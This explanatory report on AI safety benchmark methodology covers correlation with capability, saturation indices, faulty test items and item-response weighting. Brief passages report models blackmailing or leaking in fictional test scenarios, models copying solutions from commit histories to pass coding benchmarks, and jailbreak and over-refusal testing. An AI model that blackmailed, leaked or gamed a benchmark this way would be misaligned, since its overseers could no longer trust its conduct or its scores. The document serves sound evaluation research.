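Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability. Tests with similar names can give opposite results. More capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, but worse on the sycophancy test, which measures conduct. The researchers suggest this difference between knowledge and propensity may hold more widely, but warn against relying on it without measuring.

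The calibration results show how capability can get into a safety score through its formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. For a model that states the same confidence on every question, the Brier score is

(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always states 60% gets 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right on 95% and always states 85% gets 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. The second model has a much better Brier score, although only the first is perfectly calibrated. Root-mean-square calibration error omits the second term and gives 0 and 0.10, which puts the models in the right order.

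### BenchMIRT

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research non-profit the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), fitted a multidimensional version of item response theory to results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The procedure did not use the benchmarks' reasoning or safety labels, but it found two dominant dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared when they repeated the analysis.

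The table shows how some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. In Ai2's published figures, most safety tests correlate negatively with the safety dimension, presumably because the direction of such a dimension is arbitrary. The last column reverses Ai2's signs so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | 0.70 | 0.41 |
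| StrongReject (harmful requests) | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

Differences in general reasoning account for about 72% of the variation in BBQ scores (0.85²) but only about 10% for HarmBench. HarmBench's copyright items, however, align more with general reasoning, while its standard and contextual items align with safety. Stewart and colleagues also found in their HarmBench audit that the copyright items behave differently.

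The results for harmful requests are encouraging because these tests measure something that reasoning tests don't. But seven of the ten safety benchmarks mainly test responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks, so the shared "safety" dimension probably reflects refusal more than honesty or conduct as an agent. Ai2 acknowledges that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and that all the models came out by March 2025.

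BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would pass an unseen question 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method based on the model's average score on the benchmark the question came from. But the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on unseen questions. BenchMIRT's extra detail is therefore more useful for finding out what a benchmark measures than for ranking models.

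### BBQ as a reasoning test

Some BBQ questions can't be answered from the passage. For example, the model may be asked whether a man or a woman is strong when all it knows is that both go to the gym. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. A model may pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Other questions can be answered from the passage, so they are close to ordinary reading comprehension. In the Safetywashing study, the two kinds of question correlated with capability in opposite directions, so BBQ's overall correlation depends on how an evaluator combines them.

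When Desai and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on the two kinds, the resulting ranking resembled rankings from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). But OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any of the three kinds of capability test they compared it with.

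BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, according to Desai and colleagues. It also makes up a fifth of the HELM Safety average, so better reasoning alone can raise that average.

### Tests of conduct

How closely agent safety scores track capability depends on the scoring rule as well as the subject. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compares 20 models' R-Judge results with their scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. R-Judge's headline measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 correlates with MMLU at 0.76. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe, correlates at only 0.16, even though both measures come from the same answers.

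F1 also has a more basic flaw. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Because 52.7% of R-Judge's records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Measuring specificity would reveal the problem, since the program would score zero.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents use harmful tools, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and also among the least safe. The study measured capability with ratings from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had classified as an alignment test. Such ratings can therefore count as evidence about either safety or capability, depending on how the researcher labels them.

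The correlation also depends on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, more capable models tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Adding newly tested models brought the total to 40 and weakened the correlation to −0.16. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance rose from 0.08 across 21 models to 0.34 across 41. Both changes could be due to chance, but they make it risky to assume that a correlation found in one group of models will hold in another.

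### What a high correlation can't show

A test can track capability and still measure real safety. A model that understands medicine better may give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, which benefits patients even if nobody was trying to make the model safer. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties. They argue that if a good test of such a property correlates strongly with capability, later models will probably improve on it anyway, so safety researchers should work on other problems. That is reasonable advice on research priorities, but a hospital choosing a model still needs the test result.

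The correlation also doesn't establish that capability caused the improvement. Developers with large computing budgets may spend more on safety training, which would make capability and safety rise together. Using training compute instead of benchmark scores doesn't remove this problem, because compute may also correlate with safety spending.

Differences between companies suggest that safety training matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared models from seven developers after adjusting for capability. Which company developed a model explained about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of it in resisting jailbreaks. These estimates are rough because some developers had only three models, and the capability measure covers knowledge but not skill as an agent.

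### Low and negative correlations

A test that scored models by tossing a coin would easily meet the 40% standard. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not necessarily make a benchmark good.

Saturation can also lower a correlation, because measurement error makes up more of the difference between scores that are close together. Tests agree less when they compare only leading models for the same reason. Suppose that true safety scores correlate with capability at 0.8 and that measured scores have a random error of 2 points. If saturation shrinks the standard deviation of the true scores from 10 points to 1, the measured correlation falls from 0.78 to 0.36. The test would then count as independent of capability, even though the correlation fell only because its scores had become less informative.

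Saturation is a practical concern for safety tests. On *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), which ranks models on safety and capability together, about a third of the safety tasks had average scores above 0.9. ToxiGen's average in the Ai2 data was 92%, which may explain its weak correlations with both dimensions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, half of the 22 models refused every request under one jailbreak, so the paper averages results over three. The correlation between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test was 0.72 with this average and 0.50 with the single jailbreak.

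Small samples also make the 40% threshold less reliable. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is larger because eight of the 26 models in the Safetywashing study belong to the Qwen-1.5 family and so aren't independent. The study's highest correlations are much less uncertain. For example, MT-Bench's correlation of 0.787 would have an interval from about 0.57 to 0.90.

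WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Ren and colleagues count wrong answers as safe, so a model that knows more gets a lower score. They correctly conclude that a developer can't use WMDP for safetywashing, because making a model more capable lowers its score. But a correlation of −0.875 with capability is as strong as one of 0.875. The two fall on opposite sides of the 40% threshold only because the researchers apply it to the signed value.

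An index can also hide the effect of capability if it averages some scores that rise with capability and others that fall, much as averaging refusal and over-refusal tests hides strictness. Scores on TruthfulQA and WMDP's biology section both depend heavily on capability, but their standardised average would have almost no correlation with it. Evaluators therefore need to check each test as well as the finished index.

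### Adjusting for capability

Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability. An evaluator can also fit a line that predicts safety from capability and subtract the prediction from each model's safety score. In this invented example, the predicted safety score is 34 + 0.5 × capability.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Predicted safety | Adjusted score |
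|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 53 | 54 | −1 |
| B | 50 | 63 | 59 | +4 |
| C | 60 | 61 | 64 | −3 |
| D | 70 | 67 | 69 | −2 |
| E | 80 | 76 | 74 | +2 |

The rank correlation between safety and capability is 0.9. Reporting it shows readers that the safety ranking is close to a capability ranking, without changing the scores. Subtracting the safety score predicted from each model's capability moves model B from third place to first, because B is safer than predicted, and moves model D from second to fourth.

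B's developer may have learned something worth copying, but a buyer who cares about the behaviour in this test should still choose E, which scores 13 points higher. If capability makes E safer, subtracting the effect of capability removes a real advantage. A plot of safety against capability would show that E is the safest model and B is furthest above the fitted line. It would also show any curve in the relationship, which a straight line would misrepresent.

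Adjusted scores are also more sensitive to error. In the example, neighbouring models in the adjusted ranking are only 1 to 3 points apart, so random errors of 2 points could easily reorder them. Errors in the capability scores also flatten the fitted line. If a fifth of the variation in measured capability were noise, a true slope of 0.5 would appear as 0.4. The adjustment would then remove only 8 of the 10 safety points that a model gains from being 20 points more capable than average.

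Refitting the line for each new edition of an index would hide progress. If all five models became 10 points safer at the same capability, the line would rise by 10 points and every adjusted score would stay the same. To track safety over time, the evaluator would have to keep using a line fitted to the same group of older models.

Comparing one model before and after safety training avoids the need for the line. Ren and colleagues note that researchers in some fields already hold the model constant, but they doubt that this kind of practice will last. Early work on robustness to corrupted inputs used measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the test, as root-mean-square calibration error does.

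### When capability is the danger

Subtracting the score predicted from capability can be dangerously misleading for hazardous knowledge. Suppose a test reports the percentage of dangerous questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and the fitted line predicts a score of 110 − capability. Model F has a capability of 40 and scores 66, which is 4 points below its predicted 70. Model G has a capability of 90 and scores 25, which is 5 points above its predicted 20. The adjusted scores make G look 9 points safer than F, but G answers 75% of the dangerous questions correctly and F only 34%.

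G's adjusted score is still useful to someone studying how to remove dangerous knowledge, because it may mean that G's developer removed more of it than is usual for such a capable model. But the unadjusted score reflects how much help an attacker can get from G, so a regulator setting a limit on dangerous knowledge should use that one.

Many tests measure a mix of what a model knows and what it is willing to answer. Suppose one model knows the answers to 90% of dangerous questions and agrees to answer 30% of them, while another knows 30% and agrees to answer 90%. If knowledge and willingness are independent, both give dangerous answers 27% of the time. If a jailbreak makes both models answer everything, the first gives dangerous answers 90% of the time and the second 30%. Evaluators can't detect this difference from either the raw score or an adjusted one, so they have to measure hazardous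 knowledge separately, with refusals switched off or bypassed.

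## How to tell that a benchmark is saturated

Saturated benchmarks can distort a ranking and hide a correlation with capability, so evaluators need to identify them. Researchers do this in different ways, and the method they choose can determine whether a benchmark stays in an index.

### Human level, a ceiling or no separation

Some researchers compare models with people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, charts each benchmark's best score as a percentage of a human baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the best score came close to 100% of that baseline in 2025. In the same report, however, GPT-5.1 scored only about 76% on the test itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 77%. Leading models can therefore score near the human baseline and still fail many of a benchmark's tasks, which leaves room to rank them.

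Others call a benchmark saturated once scores reach a fixed ceiling. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual life of a benchmark, in which the best models start below 50%, improve, and level off at around 90% to 95%. Researchers then blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to a harder benchmark. A fixed ceiling is easy to apply, but it ignores the size of the test. On 10,000 items, scores of 92% and 96% are about 12 standard errors apart, so the test still clearly separates the two models.

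A developer's failure to report a benchmark score doesn't alone show that the benchmark is saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores for MMLU or MATH-500, two tests on which strong models score close to the maximum, but warns that a developer may also omit a score because of cost or because the result would look bad.

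In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when its top scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that models seem able to reach. They reject human performance as the standard because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because models can pass human level and still differ from one another. Their definition suits an index best because a benchmark affects a ranking only through the differences between scores.

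### Stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. The difference matters because a stagnated benchmark may become useful again. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) had already distinguished three reasons why record scores may stop rising for a long time: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. It also described benchmarks on which scores stayed flat and then rose rapidly.

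The first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles went from stagnation to something close to saturation. In conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) use it as their example of stagnation that ended after a technical breakthrough. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on it by July 2026, which only matched earlier top scores.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the model has to work out. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the commentator Alberto, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and that GPT-5.6 Sol, released three months later, scored 7.8%. Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July. Anyone who had dropped the benchmark because all models scored near zero would have missed this improvement.

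The low scores were partly due to the testing conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material. A sudden rise in scores may also come from preparation for a particular kind of test. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

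### Why the real ceiling is below 100%

If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Suppose a share f of the items is faulty and a perfect model still happens to match the key on a share g of those. Its score is

ceiling = 1 − f(1 − g)

With 9% of its items faulty, a benchmark has a ceiling of 91% if a perfect model never matches the answer key on those items, and 95.5% if it matches half the time.

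Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty questions in samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 school maths problems from GSM8K, they removed 26 badly written ones and corrected the answer to another. Those 27 problems are 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. They removed 27 of 300 questions from SVAMP, another maths test, and 86 of 250 from HotpotQA, a reading test. These counts are minimums, because the method misses a faulty question if every model's answer matches the key.

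Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K. If 9% of its problems are faulty, these models must match the answer key on at least four ninths of the faulty ones. They may do so because some badly written problems have an obvious intended answer, or because they saw the answers during training. A score higher than models could reach by solving the problems is a reason to suspect that they saw the answers.

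Stanford HAI gives a much higher error rate for GSM8K, 42%, but this appears to be a misreading. The figure comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which looks for questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers does not fit the rest of the test. Stanford HAI's chart labels the 42% "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. Faults are more common among suspicious questions than in the whole benchmark.

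A harder replacement can contain the same errors as the original benchmark. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found that errors from MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro. Faulty scoring has the same effect as a faulty answer key. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

Some tasks have no single right answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides the shortfall from a perfect score into a part that more information could remove, such as errors caused by a missing fact, and a part that depends on taste. In creative writing the second part is large, so even an excellent model cannot satisfy every judge.

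### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition into a number. It compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m ), with m = √n

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of items, and SE estimates how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance. R is the gap measured in standard errors. If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0.

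Suppose the best model scores 0.95 on a 100-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 0.92. Since m is 10, the standard error is √((0.0475 + 0.0736) / 10), or 0.110. R is the 0.03 gap between the scores divided by 0.110, or 0.27, which gives an S of 0.93. The scheme classifies saturation as very low (S below 0.01), low (up to 0.3), moderate (up to 0.7), high (up to 0.9) or very high (above 0.9), so this benchmark's saturation is very high.

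The unusual step is replacing the test size with its square root. The ordinary formula would divide by 100 instead of 10, which gives a standard error of 0.035, an R of 0.86 and an S of 0.48, or "moderate". Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the actual sizes the largest tests would almost always get a low S. But this also makes every score look less certain than it is.

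Switching to any benchmark's actual size raises S to the power √n. The table applies this to the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues use as case studies. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | S | S with actual size | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) | 0.6 |
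| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) | 8.7 |

Statisticians usually treat a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance. By that standard, scores on LiveBench and MATH-500 don't separate the first model from the fifth, but scores on the other three benchmarks do. LiveCodeBench is one of those three, even though it counts as highly saturated.

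Using the actual size would not fix the index, because the categories don't suit it. MATH-500 would drop to "low" although its top five models are indistinguishable. Five equally good models would still score differently by chance, and the highest score would exceed the lowest by about 1.6 standard errors on average, which gives an S of only 0.07.

The cutoff for high saturation and the shrunken test size partly offset each other. A benchmark counts as high only if R is below 0.6, which is much stricter than the usual cutoff of 1.96, but shrinking the test size makes R smaller. The two effects cancel at about 116 items. On larger benchmarks, S can be high even when an ordinary significance test separates the first and fifth models. On smaller ones, S can be below 0.7, too low to count as high, even when that test doesn't separate them.

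Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices matter. When they used the actual test sizes, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of 60 (18.3%) kept their category. When they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% kept their category. They say that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category, but in the table MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each move three categories. An evaluator can use S to sort benchmarks from more to less compressed, but should not retire one because of its category.

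### No ceiling in the formula

The definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but the formula has no term for how near they are. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by assumption. On a 100-item test, scores of 99% and 98% give an S of 0.97, and so do scores of 2% and 1%, because s(1 − s) is the same for 2% as for 98%. A new test that is too hard for every model would therefore count as very highly saturated.

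Real benchmarks can also have a high S without nearly perfect top scores. LiveBench has the highest S in the table, but its best models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe as stagnation. When Majumdar applied the index by type of task, the maths benchmarks with high S all had nearly perfect top scores, but most writing benchmarks had high S with top scores well below the maximum. So did Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering tests with more ambiguous questions.

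Majumdar takes this as a sign that ambiguous tasks have lower ceilings. It could equally mean that current models share a weakness that later ones won't have. S is the same in both cases, so an evaluator also has to look at the top score and estimate the real ceiling separately, for example by having experts check the items that all the best models fail.

The standard error is calculated as if the two models' errors were unrelated, but both models answer the same questions and tend to fail the same hard ones. In the 100-item example, if the better model fails five items and the weaker one fails the same five plus three more, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points instead of 3.5. Evaluators can account for this overlap if they have item-level results, but public leaderboards usually give only totals.

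### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They reviewed 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five of them, and added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties. S was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 and at least 0.9 for 14.

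They then tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | No clear difference (56 public, 4 private) |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | Higher rate for English, but the multilingual ones were 16 months younger on average |
| Human-written benchmarks resist saturation better than synthetic ones | Expert-curated ones were less saturated at similar ages; synthetic ones were too new to judge |
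| Closed answer formats saturate faster than open ones | No meaningful difference (28 closed, 31 open) |
| Older and more widely used benchmarks saturate faster | Somewhat higher S with age; no significant link with citations after adjusting for age |
| Benchmarks built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference (14 with templates, 46 without) |

Age and test size had the most consistent effects on saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. But the effect of age is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Of the benchmarks released within the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, and the trend was not statistically significant. A single snapshot also can't show how fast a benchmark saturated, because one that saturated after two years looks the same as one that took eight once both are old.

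The effect of test size is partly built into the index. If two models score 0.95 and 0.92, S is 0.93 for a test with 100 items but 0.48 for one with 10,000. More items do help to separate close models, but the study can't establish, independently of the index, that large benchmarks last longer.

The result on private test sets has received attention because hiding the questions is a common way to keep models from being trained on them. Akhtar and Reuel list the belief that hiding questions delays saturation among the myths about saturation. But the study included only four private benchmarks, far too few to show whether it does. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

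The evidence for expert curation is more encouraging but also limited, because the groups of benchmarks differed in age. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as an expert-built benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second. ARC-AGI is therefore a weaker example now, since expert curation may have delayed its saturation but didn't prevent it.

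Very few of the 60 benchmarks are safety tests (TruthfulQA and AIR-Bench are the clearest examples), so the share of safety benchmarks that are saturated could be quite different. In HELM Safety, scores on most of the refusal tests are already close to the ceiling.

### How long benchmarks last

A speaker on the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimated that most benchmarks saturate within months and that very good ones last a year or two. Stanford HAI writes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. Neither source gives a count of benchmarks, and a benchmark's lifespan depends on how saturation is defined, but several recent cases are consistent with these claims.

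GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in November 2023, when GPT-4 scored about 39%. Twenty months later, in July 2025, Grok 4 scored 87% according to Epoch AI, leaving little room for higher scores.

A replacement benchmark can need replacing within a year, as happened in the index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models. At the start of 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro from the index and added tests including CritPt, a set of physics research problems, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The best score on the index fell from 73 to 50. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original CritPt under "legacy" evaluations, along with GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and the index uses a hard subset of CritPt's second version.

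A legacy label doesn't prove that a benchmark is saturated, because Artificial Analysis may drop a test from its index for other reasons. Changes to the index affect rankings either way. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the index in fourth place in October 2026. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated, Dealing a Major Blow* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model lost that place the following week, when Artificial Analysis updated the index.

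### When saturation means mastery

Saturation is good news if models have learned to do what the test was meant to measure. Akhtar and colleagues accept this interpretation when a benchmark is valid and its top scores converge near its ceiling. An evaluator then has to show that the remaining errors come from the test, not the models.

Vendrow and colleagues tried this with their cleaned benchmarks. Faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' errors on most of the original versions. But on most of the cleaned versions, no model got everything right. Many models from January 2025 failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen, in which "it got full of ink" refers to the coffee. Some mistakes were systematic. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the earlier one more than 85% of the time. Newer models may have overcome these failures,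 but a score of 95% would not have revealed them.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about a model's true failure rate. A model that answers all 274 cleaned GSM8K problems correctly could still fail up to 1.1% of similar problems, at 95% confidence. To show that a model gives dangerous answers to fewer than one in 1,000 harmful requests, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent requests with no failures. The result would apply only to requests like those in the test, so it would be weak evidence about how the model handles a new jailbreak.

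A developer may want to show that a model is too weak to cause a certain kind of harm, but a test of dangerous capabilities can't show this if the model passes it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. The model completed more than 80% of METR's tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ended. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% interval was 60 hours.

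## How to adjust, replace and link saturated benchmarks

An evaluator whose benchmark has saturated can repair it, change how much each item counts, make it harder or drop it. Each of these changes what a score means, so a long-running index also needs a way to link scores from before and after the change. Repair usually comes first, because faulty items can stop scores from rising while models are still improving.

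### Repairing faulty items

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In most of these, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

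The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

Models' training data had also included some of the answers, so removing the 82 tasks would not have fixed the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

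Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found only 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. Much of the difference arises because OpenAI's totals include tasks with tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, OpenAI's two estimates fall to 23.3% and 24.7%.

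The best score on SWE-bench Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is about 587 solved tasks, but by the lower estimate of broken tasks, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests can explain about 30 of these. In the other 26 or more, the model met requirements that were hidden, misleading or needlessly strict. It may have guessed well or had access to the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

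Repair worked better for FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly unpublished. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time the corrected version came out a month later, the share with errors had reached 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which leaves 338. Epoch AI could keep most of the faulty problems because a mathematician can usually fix a wrong answer or an ambiguous statement.

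The correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch AI posts in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty version was therefore nearly as useful for comparing models' maths ability, but it understated how close they were to the ceiling. An index should treat the corrected version as a new benchmark, since otherwise every model tested after June would seem to have improved.

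Small repairs are easier if the evaluator has kept the models' answers. In January, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported two faulty problems. One had a grading error, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and gave credit to five model configurations. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI had to rerun the problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Two versions of GPT-5.2 got both problems right, which added roughly four points to their scores on a set of about 50 problems.

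### Giving items different weights

On a benchmark without faulty items, the evaluator can still get more information from the answers by weighting the items differently. An ordinary score weights every item equally, while item response theory gives more weight to items with high discrimination. Suppose half the items on a 100-item test have a discrimination of 2 and the other half have a discrimination of 0.5. Model A fails five items in the first half, and model B fails five in the second. Both score 95%, but A gets 92% of the weighted points and B gets 98%, so B has the higher estimated ability.

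Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied this to six safety benchmarks. On one, a set of 1,000 attacks by human testers, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with scores of 95.7% and 99.9% could be almost five units apart in estimated ability.

Much of this separation comes from the shape of the curve. The logit of a score p,

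logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

stretches the ends of the percentage scale in the same way. It turns 95.7% into 3.1 and 99.9% into 6.9, a difference of 3.8, without any information about individual items. The fitted abilities also rank the models almost exactly as the plain scores do, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

Stretching the scale doesn't make the measurements more precise. A model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 prompts has failed one of them. With 95% confidence, its true failure rate on such prompts is between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. Small differences between the safest models are therefore mostly noise. Reweighting is most useful a little below the ceiling, where models still fail enough items for the pattern of failures to be informative.

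For safety tests, this kind of weighting has the same drawback as PCA. It may give little weight to a prompt about a rare but serious hazard because that prompt has little in common with the rest of the test. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait, and that labeling each answer only as safe or unsafe discards information about severity.

### Short and adaptive tests

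Saturated benchmarks also waste money, because the evaluator pays to run hundreds of prompts that every good model handles safely. To avoid this, the evaluator can use a fixed short test, which keeps only the most informative items, or an adaptive test, which chooses items for each model. An adaptive test starts by assuming the model has average ability, picks the most informative item at that level, updates the ability estimate from the answer, and repeats.

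Spagliardi and colleagues tested both kinds of short test on models held out of the fit, comparing the tests' rankings of ten models with the full benchmark's. The table gives the average rank correlation at the length where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so that row uses the longest test they tried.

| Benchmark | All items | Items in short test | Adaptive | Fixed | Random items |
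|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using six prompts instead of 5,694 cuts the number by 99.9%. Spagliardi and colleagues give 99.7% in the conference abstract, which would mean about 17 prompts. But random items did as well as the method's selection on HarmBench, and much better on SafetyBench.

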